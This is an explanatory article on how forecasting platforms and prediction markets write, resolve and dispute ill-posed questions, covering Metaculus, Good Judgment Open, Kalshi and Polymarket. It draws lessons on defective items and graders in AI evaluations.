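# How forecasting tournaments handle ill-posed questions, and what AI evaluations can learn from them

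## What forecasting questions and evaluation items are, and how they can be ill-posed

In a forecasting tournament, people and, increasingly, AI systems assign probabilities to future events and receive scores once the outcomes are clear. An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do by giving it many questions or tasks and counting its successes. Both work only if each question has a right answer that the grader can identify.

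Some questions have no such answer. In 2022, 168 people forecast an answer to the question *Will Russia order a general mobilization by January 1, 2023?* on Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments. Russia ordered a partial mobilization that September. The question's rules did not adequately cover this case, so Metaculus canceled the question and did not score anyone's forecasts.

AI evaluation items can also be ill-posed. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions for AI systems, included an item in which the model had to name the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson, a synthetic element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each of which lasted about a millisecond, and calculations predict that the element would be a solid at room temperature. A model that answers radon,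 the rarest noble gas that occurs in nature, gets no credit.

Questions like these are ill-posed: nobody can fix the correct answer fairly from what the text says.

### From open date to final score

A tournament question usually takes the form "Will X happen before date Y?" It comes with resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which outcomes count as which answer, by what date and on what evidence. Metaculus' *FAQ* compares the criteria to a legal contract, since forecasters who take part agree to be scored by them. If two careful readers interpret the criteria in different but equally reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

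Forecasting begins on the open date. From then on, the platform tries not to change the question's text, because any change could alter the meaning of existing forecasts. Forecasters can revise their forecasts until the close date. A resolver then makes the official decision on the outcome, called the resolution. The resolver may be a person, a panel, a vote or a computer program; on Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve questions. Finally, the platform computes scores and ranks the forecasters.

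An event can happen before a question's scheduled close date, and a forecaster who reads the news first could then enter 99%. Platforms deal with this by closing questions retroactively. Under Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, only forecasts made by the end of the day before the official closing date count, even if the site kept accepting forecasts while staff checked what had happened.

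The wording of a forecasting question matters because people commit to forecasts before they know what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* invited people and bots to forecast on reader-suggested questions about politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Only forecasts in place on January 17 counted toward the rankings and the split of a $10,000 prize pool; later updates affected only the site's general leaderboards. Entrants therefore committed in January to questions whose wording had to hold up whatever happened during the rest of the year. The previous year's contest had 2,975 participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, so a badly worded question in a contest that size can affect many people.

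Platforms also need to be able to annul a failed question, which means removing it from scoring, whatever name the platform gives this. Metaculus uses two labels, "Ambiguous" and "Annulled", for different reasons. A question can be annulled long before it is due to close. Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), a question about ordering through major AI interfaces, opened on January 10, 2025 and was due to close at the end of December, but Metaculus annulled it on January 30. By then, about 1,300 people had forecast on it, with a combined estimate of 75%.

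### Scored platforms and prediction markets

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are scored platforms. They collect a probability from each forecaster, combine the probabilities into a crowd forecast and track each forecaster's accuracy. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi get probabilities from trading instead. Their users buy and sell "event contracts" on yes-or-no questions at prices between $0 and $1, which reflect a chance between 0% and 100%, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. A Yes contract normally pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so anyone who thinks the chance is higher than 26% has a reason to buy at 26 cents, and their buying pushes the price up. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

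The difference matters when a question turns out to be ill-posed. A scored platform can delete the question, wasting the forecasters' effort, but a market operator is holding traders' money and has to give it to someone.

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. She danced on stage, but viewers could not tell whether she was singing. Kalshi cited a rule for ambiguous cases and settled at the last price before it had paused trading, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No (Fortune, 2026). Polymarket, where traders had exchanged more than $10 million on the question, resolved it as Yes, and the decision was disputed. According to CBS News, one Kalshi user complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that regulates prediction markets.

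### How the scoring works

The Brier score, a standard score for yes/no questions, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Take a forecaster who really believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Going up to 90% to look decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and retreating to a safe 50% also gives 0.25. In general, for a belief p and a report q, the expected score is

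p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's report q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probability. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking formulas lack it. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting an honest 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Since lower scores are better, this formula would reward exaggeration.

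Good Judgment Open publishes Brier scores in another form, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. A 70% forecast on an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 2. On yes/no questions this is twice the binary score, so halving it makes the two comparable.

A raw score is still a poor measure of skill, since some questions are much easier than others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise. The usual remedy is to compare forecasters with one another. Good Judgment Open averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores, subtracts the average of the crowd's median daily scores over the same days, and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Someone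 who averages 0.10 against a crowd median of 0.16, and who was active on half the days, gets (0.10 − 0.16) × 0.5 = −0.03, where a negative score means they did better than the crowd. Skipping a question yields 0, so forecasters can skip questions whose wording they distrust without hurting their ranking. Once they have made a forecast, though, they cannot withdraw, even if they notice a flaw in the question the next day.

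A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their honest probability of how a question will resolve. If an ill-posed question is worded so loosely that the resolver might decide either way on the same facts, forecasters should expect to score best by reporting the probability that the resolver will decide yes, which may differ from their probability that the event will happen.

### AI evaluations in the same terms

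An AI evaluation consists of items, each a single question or task. Each item has a prompt, which is the text the model receives. Many items also have an environment, which is anything else the model can look at or use, such as a folder of program files or a web browser. A grader then marks the result. The grader may be an answer key for an exam question, or a rubric applied by a person or another model for an essay. For a programming task, it is often a set of software tests that run the model's code.

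The marks then go into an aggregate score. The Stanford AIMS Lab lays out results from Humanity's Last Exam as a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each of 1,792 items. Each filled cell contains a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for an incorrect one, and a model's headline percentage is the average of its row. Only 39% of the cells are filled, so two rows may cover rather different sets of items.

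Someone usually bases a decision on that percentage. A business may use it to choose between two models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, and its results inform decisions about safeguards or release. The direction of an error matters here, because wrongly marking a capable model as failing an item makes the system look safer than it is, while wrongly marking an incapable one as passing can hold up a harmless product.

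Most parts of an evaluation item correspond to parts of a tournament. The prompt corresponds to the question text, and the grader serves as both the resolution criteria and the resolver. The main difference is when the answer becomes known. Forecasting question writers don't know the outcome, so they have to write rules that cover events that haven't happened yet. The writer of an exam item normally records the answer in advance, and may record the wrong one.

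AI evaluations need a wider term than "ill-posed", because an item can be clear and still be scored wrongly. An item is defective when an error in the prompt, environment, answer key or grader keeps its score from showing whether the tested ability is present. For example, a programming prompt may be perfectly clear, but if one of the tests looks for a function name that the prompt never mentions, the grader will reject correct solutions. Defects are common enough to matter. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam to have wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Auditors of coding benchmarks have also found many defects.

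### Seven faults

The ways in which a question or item can go wrong fall into seven groups.

1. Wording with two reasonable readings: did Cardi B "perform" at a show where she danced but may not have sung?
2. An outcome the criteria do not cover: Russia ordered a partial mobilization, and the criteria made no adequate provision for one.
3. A false or overturned assumption: the noble-gas item takes for granted that oganesson is a gas.
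4. A missing or changed source: the US government never published an unemployment rate for October 2025, because a shutdown had halted the surveys behind it.
5. Facts that stay unclear: Russian soldiers may well have entered Kyiv in early 2022 in the numbers a Metaculus question required, but no clear evidence settled it.
6. Criteria that can realistically resolve only one way: a news report could prove that some prediction market had cost its users $1 million, but proving that none had would take an absurd amount of research.
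7. Clear criteria that miss the question people meant: North Korea test-fired missiles in 2006, but the exchange TradeSports ruled against traders who had bet on a launch, because its contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense and the department would not give it.

One fault in a question can cause another. Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* drew 760 forecasters. After the confused fighting of February, Metaculus could have left the question open in the hope of a clearer event later in the year, but the only possible results would then have been Yes and annulment. The question could no longer resolve No, because Russian troops might already have entered Kyiv.

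Such a question removes the incentive that a proper scoring rule gives forecasters to report what they believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a clear Yes is 20% does best to report 20% on a well-posed question. But if the question can only resolve Yes or be annulled, a report of 100% gets a perfect score of 0 whenever the question is scored, and a forecaster who realizes this will enter 100% whatever they believe about the war.

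The missile contract differs from the rest of the list because, strictly speaking, it was not ill-posed. Anyone could work out the correct resolution from the text, but that resolution no longer showed whether North Korea had launched a missile. Tighter wording can make this fault more likely, so Good Judgment Open leaves some of its questions loose on purpose. Its staff argue that one or two precisely defined scenarios may miss the way a big event actually unfolds. Loose wording gives the resolver more discretion, and forecasters have to trust the staff to use it sensibly.

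All seven faults have counterparts in AI testing, though some look different there. When a model finds a correct solution that the item's author never thought of, the criteria do not cover that outcome. An item for web-browsing agents loses its source when the live website changes its layout and the grader can no longer find the button it checks for. When specialists disagree in print about a point of biology, the facts are unclear and the answer key picks a side. An item whose grader accepts an empty reply can resolve only one way. The closest counterpart to the missile contract is a multiple-choice test on laboratory methods used as a proxy for the ability to do laboratory work. Even if every answer in the key is right, the people deciding on safeguards may not learn what they wanted to know from the score.

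A careful reader could have caught several of these faults before the question opened, including the vague word "perform", but would have had little reason to expect the loss of the October 2025 unemployment figure. Semafor's *Some US economic data lost for good because of shutdown* (2025) reported that the gap was the first in 77 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also could not collect that month's survey data on consumer prices. A question writer who named the official unemployment rate as a source that summer would have been following good practice.

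## Writing and screening questions before they open

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advise writers to name a second source in advance in case a statistic is missing. Moderators vet the drafts with Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, and the two documents cover a question's path from first idea to launch.

### From draft to launch

Many ideas are too big for one question. Metaculus suggests splitting "Will the US decline as a world power?" into questions that someone can check, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. The question writer also adds about 100 words of background for forecasters who don't know the subject. Metaculus does not want questions about when a particular person will die, and it discourages questions that could give someone a reason to break the law if the stakes were high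 enough.

Metaculus wants resolution criteria to leave the resolver little discretion, so the writer defines the important terms and gives examples of what counts. Moderators check that the headline doesn't make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. They also try to avoid questions that depend on someone using particular words, such as one about when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. Metaculus explains that public figures under pressure to make a statement often choose vague or softened words, and forecasters then argue about whether those words count.

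Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work. This pushes writers toward published figures that staff can look up quickly, such as an inflation rate, and away from questions that would require a survey, such as whether most biology laboratories use a certain AI tool.

When question writers name a source, they must decide whether they are asking about the source or about the world. "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about what the World Health Organization does, so another body's announcement can't resolve it. A question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is about temperature, so another agency's data could serve as a fallback. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer unless the writer stresses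 otherwise.

Sources also make mistakes. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization once published a figure for Pakistan that was a thousand times too high, and corrected it after Good Judgment Open got in touch. Agencies also revise figures that weren't mistakes. Good Judgment Open resolves questions using the first figure published, so a writer who wants a revised figure, for GDP for example, has to specify that in the question.

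Dates need the same care. A phrase like "in the next 100 years" is hard to interpret a decade after the question opened, so Metaculus asks for absolute dates and a time zone. Good Judgment Open uses Pacific Time by default, which can decide an outcome. A product released in Beijing at 3 p.m. on January 1 meets a deadline of "before January 1" because it is still 11 p.m. on December 31 in California. Questions that use "before" and "as of" can also resolve differently. A country that leaves a treaty in March and rejoins in October has left it before December 31, but is a member as of December 31.

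The writer then looks for outcomes that the criteria would miss, such as a court blocking an order that a president has signed. Good Judgment Open has a standing rule for this case. The court's action makes no difference to a question about an announcement, but if the question is about a policy taking effect, a court order that stops it in time means the event has not happened. Standing rules mean writers don't have to repeat such details in every question, although forecasters have to know where to find them. Metaculus also asks writers to consider how their criteria would work if something completely unexpected happened. Nobody can list such events, but a general fallback helps, such as letting the resolver choose the closest substitute if the named source disappears.

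Volunteer moderators, elected by Metaculus users, review the draft, usually within a week or two. They can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Highly controversial topics need careful review by two people, and a moderator who wants to make an exception to a guideline is supposed to get a second opinion. Language models can now do some of this screening. The writer can still change the text in response to feedback until the open date. After that, forecasters can usually expect no more than clarifications. Metaculus supports its rules with examples rather than experiments, so it is hard to tell how many failures each rule prevents.

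### The clairvoyance test

Question writers can quickly catch many unclear questions by imagining that they are asking someone who can see the whole future. If that person would need clarification before answering, the question isn't ready. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because countries now rarely declare war and often call their wars something else.

This test comes from decision analysis, a method for making business and policy decisions using explicit probabilities. Metaculus credits it to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that began in 2011, but the test is much older. The earliest statement of it appears to be in a paper that Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute presented in November 1972. A journal published the work as *Probability Encoding in Decision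 Analysis* (1975), and *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprinted the conference paper.

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein described how to interview an expert to get a probability. Before asking for numbers, the interviewer had to define the uncertain quantity clearly enough that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking anything further. Their example of a definition that was too vague was the price of wheat in 1974. The clairvoyant would need to know the amount and kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether the interviewer meant the buying or the selling price. Their improved version was the closing price of durum wheat on June 30, 1975, at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. This still omits the amount, so the clairvoyant would have to assume the exchange's usual unit.

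Ronald Howard had used the clairvoyant earlier in decision analysis to value information, without concern for how questions were worded. In a 1966 article that Howard and Matheson also reprinted, he imagined a company bidding for a contract and calculated how much it should pay a clairvoyant for information. Learning the lowest competing bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the company's own costs.

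A clairvoyant knows things that a resolver can't find out, so a question can pass the test and still be impossible to resolve. A clairvoyant would know how many Russian soldiers entered Kyiv in early 2022, but Metaculus had to rely on public evidence, which was unclear. To guard against this, a writer can imagine a clairvoyant who sees only future newspapers and public records.

A question can also pass the test and measure the wrong thing. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question asking whether any incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life by 2018. The person asking wants to know about conflict between states there. A clairvoyant could answer immediately, but the answer would be yes even if a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. Parallel Forecast adapted this from a real Good Judgment Project question, which was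 meant to track Chinese aggression, but its resolution came to depend on a Chinese fisherman who had stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

Money can widen the gap between what a question measures and what it was meant to measure. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) describes a Polymarket question about how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Under the rules, the count was the account's total at the end of the week minus its total at the start, so deleting old tweets lowered it. Someone tipped Soulja Boy a couple of hundred dollars during a livestream and offered more for deleting tweets. He deleted many, and at least one trader made $30,000. A clairvoyant could have given the exact count in advance, but that count would have been a poor measure of how often Soulja Boy tweets.

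### Parallel's failure modes and numbered definitions

Parallel Forecast produced a dictionary of AI terms for forecasting questions and a list of ways technical questions go wrong. The list includes vague terms, such as "AGI", and underspecification, where the criteria do not cover a possible outcome. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human transcribers. An article might find that the software makes fewer errors in a few settings and more in most others, and the resolver could not decide the question from the criteria.

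In a spurious resolution, an event meets a question's criteria but has nothing to do with what the writer wanted to know. For example, the question "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" could resolve Yes if the US government took over Ford to run its car factories, because Ford also had a research division working on self-driving cars.

A trivial pathway is harder to notice, because the resolution can be fair. Parallel Forecast gives the example of asking when an AI system will beat humans at the video game Angry Birds without hardcoded knowledge. The question's writer wants to learn how fast AI is improving at reasoning about physical objects. But few people were entering the game's annual AI competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether any well-funded team would try. A forecaster could predict the date well by studying research budgets, without knowing anything about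 how hard the game is for a machine.

Two other failures on the list concern exact thresholds and scoring incentives. Asking when AI will be able to do 100% of jobs may give a very different date from asking about 99.999%, since a few unusual jobs could be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. On a question about whether the world will end, forecasters do best to enter the lowest probability the site allows, because no points will be awarded if it does end.

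The dictionary lets many questions share one definition of a vague term. According to Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines*, each entry should have a definition, examples of things that count and examples of things that don't. Definitions change, though, and a forecaster who commits under one definition shouldn't be scored under another. Parallel Forecast therefore numbers each release of the dictionary, using the system programmers use to show whether new software still works with older code. If a question writer adds a tag with the version number, later edits to the dictionary don't change the question's meaning. A tag without a number refers to the latest stable release, so a definition may change after people have forecast. Writers mark a term with ^ when they depart from the dictionary's definition.

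Parallel Forecast described the released version, 0.3.0, as still unstable. Version numbers also can't keep a definition relevant. A question tied to an old definition of "human-level" keeps its meaning even if researchers no longer care about that standard.

### Precision and relevance

Writers can fix most of these faults by adding detail, but each detail can move the question further from what people wanted to know. Metaculus, which compares criteria to a contract, generally adds the detail anyway. Good Judgment Open sometimes leaves it out, especially in questions about military operations, where it may ask in plain language whether a ground offensive will begin without defining "offensive" precisely. Its staff also generally refuse to tell forecasters how they would rule on a hypothetical scenario, since they want to see all the details first.

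David Manheim, who writes about forecasting methods, discusses questions about H.R.2280 in the comments under the blog post *Systematizing Epistemics*. H.R.2280 was a US bill about straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun on behalf of another. Asking whether Democrats will pass H.R.2280 with 51 votes in the Senate is clear, but the question resolves No if Congress puts the same provisions into a larger bill. Manheim would prefer to ask whether the current Congress will enact a bill like H.R.2280. The resolver might then have to judge a bill that does only part of what H.R.2280 would have done.

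Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that H.R.2280 itself becomes law, a 15% chance that its provisions become law by another route, and an 8% chance that Congress enacts only a weaker bill. The chance that the provisions become law is then 10% + 15% = 25%. On a narrow question about H.R.2280 becoming law, the forecaster would answer 10%, which is too low for a reader who wants to know about the provisions. On the broad question, the forecaster would answer between 25% and 33%, depending on how they expect the resolver to treat a weaker bill, so the forecast could be too high for that reader.

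The narrow question is therefore off by 15 percentage points and the broad one by at most 8. A narrow question leaves out some of the ways an event can happen, while a broad one adds uncertainty about borderline cases. Narrow wording works well when an event can happen in only one or two ways, and broad wording works better when there are many ways, few borderline cases and a resolver whom forecasters trust.

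### Rules versus intent

Even when a question is carefully written, an event may fit its wording but not its purpose, or the reverse. The resolver then has to choose which to follow. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this to the choice between American accounting standards, which rely mainly on detailed rules, and international standards, which rely more on general principles that accountants apply with judgment.

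One argument for resolving questions by their intent is that forecasts should serve the people who use them. A health agency that asks how many COVID-19 cases will occur in the first half of 2020 wants to plan for the disease. If the resolver counts only confirmed cases, forecasters will partly be predicting how quickly governments roll out tests. More rules won't necessarily help, because nobody can foresee every situation and a long list of rules can make a question look more predictable than it is. Manheim gives the example of a data source that shuts down, leaves an old number on its website and recommends a replacement. A resolver who insists on the named source would score everyone against an outdated number.

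One argument for following the written rules is that the text is the only thing all forecasters share. The writer's intent may be clear only to a few colleagues. Clear rules also protect forecasters from a biased or careless resolver. One commenter on Manheim's post became much less comfortable using Polymarket after concluding that it had changed the criteria for its US election market. The commenter thought that uncertainty about resolutions does more harm than an occasional resolution that doesn't match the question's intent.

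Manheim's compromise is to follow the question's intent when the wording is ambiguous, and the wording when it is clear. The same commenter objected that people disagree about what is clear, and had seen a forecaster struggle with a question that the commenter and the question's writer both found completely unambiguous. This is a serious problem for the compromise, because someone has to decide whether the wording is clear before knowing which rule applies.

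In practice, platforms mix the two approaches. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes the resolution criteria as the main guide but also gives weight to the intent behind the market when it was created. Even Metaculus departs from strict rules when it assumes that a question is about the true answer, not the named source. Manifold users write and resolve their own questions. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz promises to fix any question whose text doesn't match its clear intent as soon as someone points this out. Anyone who bets before then without raising the problem does so at their own risk. This rule gives traders a reason to report faults early, but it works only if they accept that the text may change after they bet.

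The rules side has the stronger argument when forecasters can't see the question writer's intent. Its argument is much weaker if the writer states the purpose in the question before the question opens, as Manheim also recommends. A sentence such as "This question is meant to track infections, not testing" gives every forecaster the same information about how the resolver will treat a doubtful case. It takes a minute to write, and neither side has much reason to object.

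### One question, three rewrites

Take the draft "Will an AI system do a scientist's job by 2028?" Two careful readers could disagree about nearly every part of it. A scientist may be a field biologist or a mathematician, the job may include teaching and applying for grants, and "by 2028" may mean the start or the end of that year. A first rewrite settles these points:

> Before January 1, 2028 (UTC), will an AI system be able to carry out computational chemistry projects as well as a chemist with a PhD and two years of experience?

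This removes the ambiguous wording. It also drops every other science, along with laboratory work, teaching and supervision. And a clairvoyant would still ask which projects the writer means, and who decides whether the AI system did them "as well as" the chemist. A second rewrite answers that:

> Before January 1, 2028 (UTC), will a peer-reviewed journal publish a study in which an AI system and such a chemist separately complete the same 20 assigned projects, and a panel of three chemists, who do not know who wrote which report, judges the AI system's report at least as good as the chemist's on 10 or more projects?

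The fault removed here is underspecification, since the first rewrite had no standard for success. The clairvoyant can now answer. But choosing a problem worth working on is a large part of a scientist's job, and in this study someone else assigns the projects. The rewrite has also opened a trivial pathway. The question resolves No if nobody runs such a study, or if a journal takes too long to review it, however good AI systems have become. A forecaster might sensibly enter 3% while believing that an AI system could pass easily. A third rewrite closes that pathway:

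> In October 2027, this question's sponsor will run the study described above, using the three AI systems ranked highest on a named public leaderboard on October 1. The sponsor will publish the results by December 15. Will at least one system match the chemist on 10 or more of the 20 projects? If the sponsor never starts the study, the question will be annulled.

Forecasters can now concentrate on what the AI systems can do, but the question's meaning has narrowed again. "An AI system" now means three publicly known systems, which excludes any stronger system a company keeps private, and "by 2028" now means one month in 2027. The writer still has to plan for a leaderboard that shuts down and a sponsor who abandons the study halfway. Otherwise, a sponsor who saw embarrassing early results could void the question by cancelling the study.

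The third version easily meets Metaculus' 15-minute limit because the resolver only has to read the published result, but the sponsor has to do the work instead. Three AI systems and one chemist would each complete 20 projects, producing 80 reports. If each of the three panel members spends an hour on each report, grading takes 240 hours. The sponsor also has to pay the chemist for the 20 projects.

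A sponsor who cares about the original question could include it in the background section as a statement of intent and add a few easier-to-resolve questions about other parts of the job. One of these could ask how many chemists US employers report in the official employment statistics, and specify a fallback source in case the government doesn't publish them.

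## Deciding outcomes and settling disputes

Once an event has happened, or its deadline has passed, a resolver compares the facts with the resolution criteria. Usually this is easy, because a team has won or an agency has published a number. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open mostly leave hard cases to staff, while Kalshi can refer them to a committee. On Polymarket, the holders of a digital token vote on them.

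### Platform staff

The staff of Good Judgment Open rely on public evidence and news reports to decide outcomes. They give the most weight to outlets with good reputations in countries with a free press, and less to small local ones. A source they normally distrust may still be credible for a specific purpose, as SANA, Syria's official news agency, may be on what the Syrian government has announced. Forecasters can suggest a resolution, but the staff make the final decision.

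At Metaculus, administrators start from the text of the criteria and use common sense to fill small gaps. For example, a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 clearly excludes the bombings of 1945. Common sense helped less with a question about whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The writer hadn't known that Facebook had already introduced one before the question opened, and Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous.

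Metaculus resolves questions from the criteria and rarely uses the background section, so a question writer who wants a statement of purpose to guide the resolver should put it in the criteria.

Metaculus wants forecasters who find a flaw in a question to alert the administrators early. If nobody mentioned the flaw while the question was open, Metaculus asks for stronger evidence. Without this rule, a forecaster could notice a flaw, keep quiet, and complain only if the resolution went against them.

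Staff can resolve questions quickly and cheaply, and on a scored platform they have little to gain from choosing one answer over another. But the same organization approves the question, resolves it and hears the complaints.

### Named panels

For questions that could be among its most important 1%, Metaculus sometimes names a Resolution Council in the criteria, a person or group with the authority to choose the resolution that best fits the question. A council makes an ambiguous resolution less likely, but forecasters still have to guess how it will read a vague term. They can look up what its members have written on the subject, though this may become less useful if a member is unavailable and Metaculus appoints a replacement.

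Kalshi's markets team normally decides outcomes, and traders can only ask it to settle a market, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. In disputed cases, an Outcome Review Committee drawn from Kalshi's board can make a binding decision. Under contract terms published by Kalshi, the company decides whether to start a review.

The committee can also choose a payout between $0 and $1. Traders had expected a market on Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, to resolve Yes if he died, but Kalshi applied a special rule for the death of a contract's subject. After a backlash, it reimbursed all fees and net losses, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. Kalshi then filed an amendment with its regulator to spell out the rule, including the committee's power to set a fair value. The company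 called the amendment a clarification of existing practice, but traders did not have the clearer text when they bet.

### Bonds, challenges and a token vote

Polymarket leaves most resolutions to UMA, a system that runs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. UMA accepts a claim about the world unless someone puts up money to challenge it. Polymarket describes these steps:

1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
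2. **Challenge window.** Anyone can object within two hours. If nobody does, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. **Dispute.** A challenger posts a bond of the same size. The first dispute leads to a new proposal with its own challenge window, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote.
4. **Debate.** For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and arguments on UMA's chat server.
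5. **Vote.** Token holders vote over about 48 hours. They submit encrypted votes on the first day and reveal them on the second, so nobody can copy the others.

A disputed resolution takes four to six days in total. Voters can choose Yes, No, "too early" (for example, if a match is still being played) or, rarely, an even split that pays both sides 50 cents. According to Polymarket, if the vote supports the proposer, the proposer gets their bond back plus half of the challenger's. Otherwise, the challenger gets their bond back plus half of the proposer's.

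A challenger with no bet on the market therefore risks $750 to win $375. If p is the chance that the vote goes the challenger's way, a dispute is worthwhile when

375p > 750(1 − p),

which means p must be above two-thirds. This discourages frivolous disputes, but a trader with a large bet has a different calculation. Suppose a trader's shares will pay $10,000 if the challenge succeeds and nothing if it fails. With one bond at risk, the dispute is worthwhile when 10,375p > 750(1 − p), or p is above about 7%. In a big market, then, losing traders have good reason to dispute even a resolution that is probably right.

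Bad proposals cause disputes too. Some newcomers proposed wrong answers at the urging of people who planned to dispute the proposal and take part of the bond. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reported that 37 experienced proposers had made 96% of recent Polymarket proposals, with 99.7% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. In September 2025, Polymarket began limiting proposals to an approved list, although anyone can still dispute them. Disputes fell by 68% in the first month compared with August, and incorrect proposals by 59%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The mix of markets may also have changed between those months, but the drop is large for a reform that did not change how questions were worded.

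Voters must lock up, or "stake", their tokens, and each staked token counts as one vote. Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a result is valid only if voters cast at least 5 million tokens and 65% of staked tokens back the same answer. Otherwise, the vote moves to the next round. Voters who miss a vote or choose the losing answer forfeit 0.1% of their stake to those who chose the winning answer.

The system has no outside answer key, so a vote counts as "wrong" if it differs from the winning answer. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* justifies this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. It argues that voters who can't coordinate are most likely to agree on the truth. That is plausible for the score of a football match, but in a borderline case voters may expect one another to follow an earlier ruling or the opinion of a few large holders.

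Large holders could also bet on a market and then vote for their own side. Someone with $1 million in staked tokens would lose only about $1,000 for a wrong vote, and nothing if enough others voted the same way. In July 2025, the top ten voters held about 6.5 million tokens, equal to 30% of the tokens used in an average vote, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. They would have needed support from many other voters to reach 65%. The Defiant found no proof of manipulation.

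UMA co-founder Hart Lambur told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that voters have a strong incentive to be honest, since their tokens would become worthless if people stopped trusting the system. This is a good argument for holders whose tokens are worth more than their bets, but a weaker one for someone with a small holding and a large bet. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's resolution process is open to manipulation.

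Token votes have produced at least one result that is hard to defend. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump before April jumped from 9% to 100% in about a day and resolved Yes, although there was no official agreement. CoinDesk (2025) reported that Polymarket called the resolution unexpected but denied that it was a market failure that would justify refunds.

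Sometimes the structure of a market prevents a correct resolution. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, which both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi won. Polymarket's system allowed only one winning outcome. Other Polymarket markets are resolved without a vote. In its short-term markets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall, a program decides the outcome by comparing two average prices from a data feed.

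### Clarifying a question after it opens

Platforms can sometimes prevent a dispute by clarifying a question before it closes, but this can be unfair to people who have already forecast. Suppose a question asks whether a city will open a new metro line by the end of the year. Ana thinks "open" means carrying passengers and forecasts 30%. Ben thinks a ribbon-cutting ceremony is enough and forecasts 80%. After 60 of the question's 100 days, the platform announces that a ceremony counts, and Ana moves to 80%. The ceremony takes place on the last day, so the question resolves as yes.

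Ana's daily Brier score was 0.49 for 60 days and 0.04 for 40, so she averaged 0.31, while Ben averaged 0.04. They may have agreed completely about the metro, and Ana's reading of the question was reasonable. If the platform had clarified the question on day two, her average would have been about 0.05.

Metaculus prefers to clarify questions that haven't been open long. It may also clarify older ones if the criteria contradict each other, or if it can add detail without changing the meaning much. Forecasters who dislike a clarification can withdraw from the question, keeping their scores so far but earning no more, good or bad. Good Judgment Open doesn't let forecasters withdraw. It adds dated official clarifications to the question's description so that forecasters can see when the text changed.

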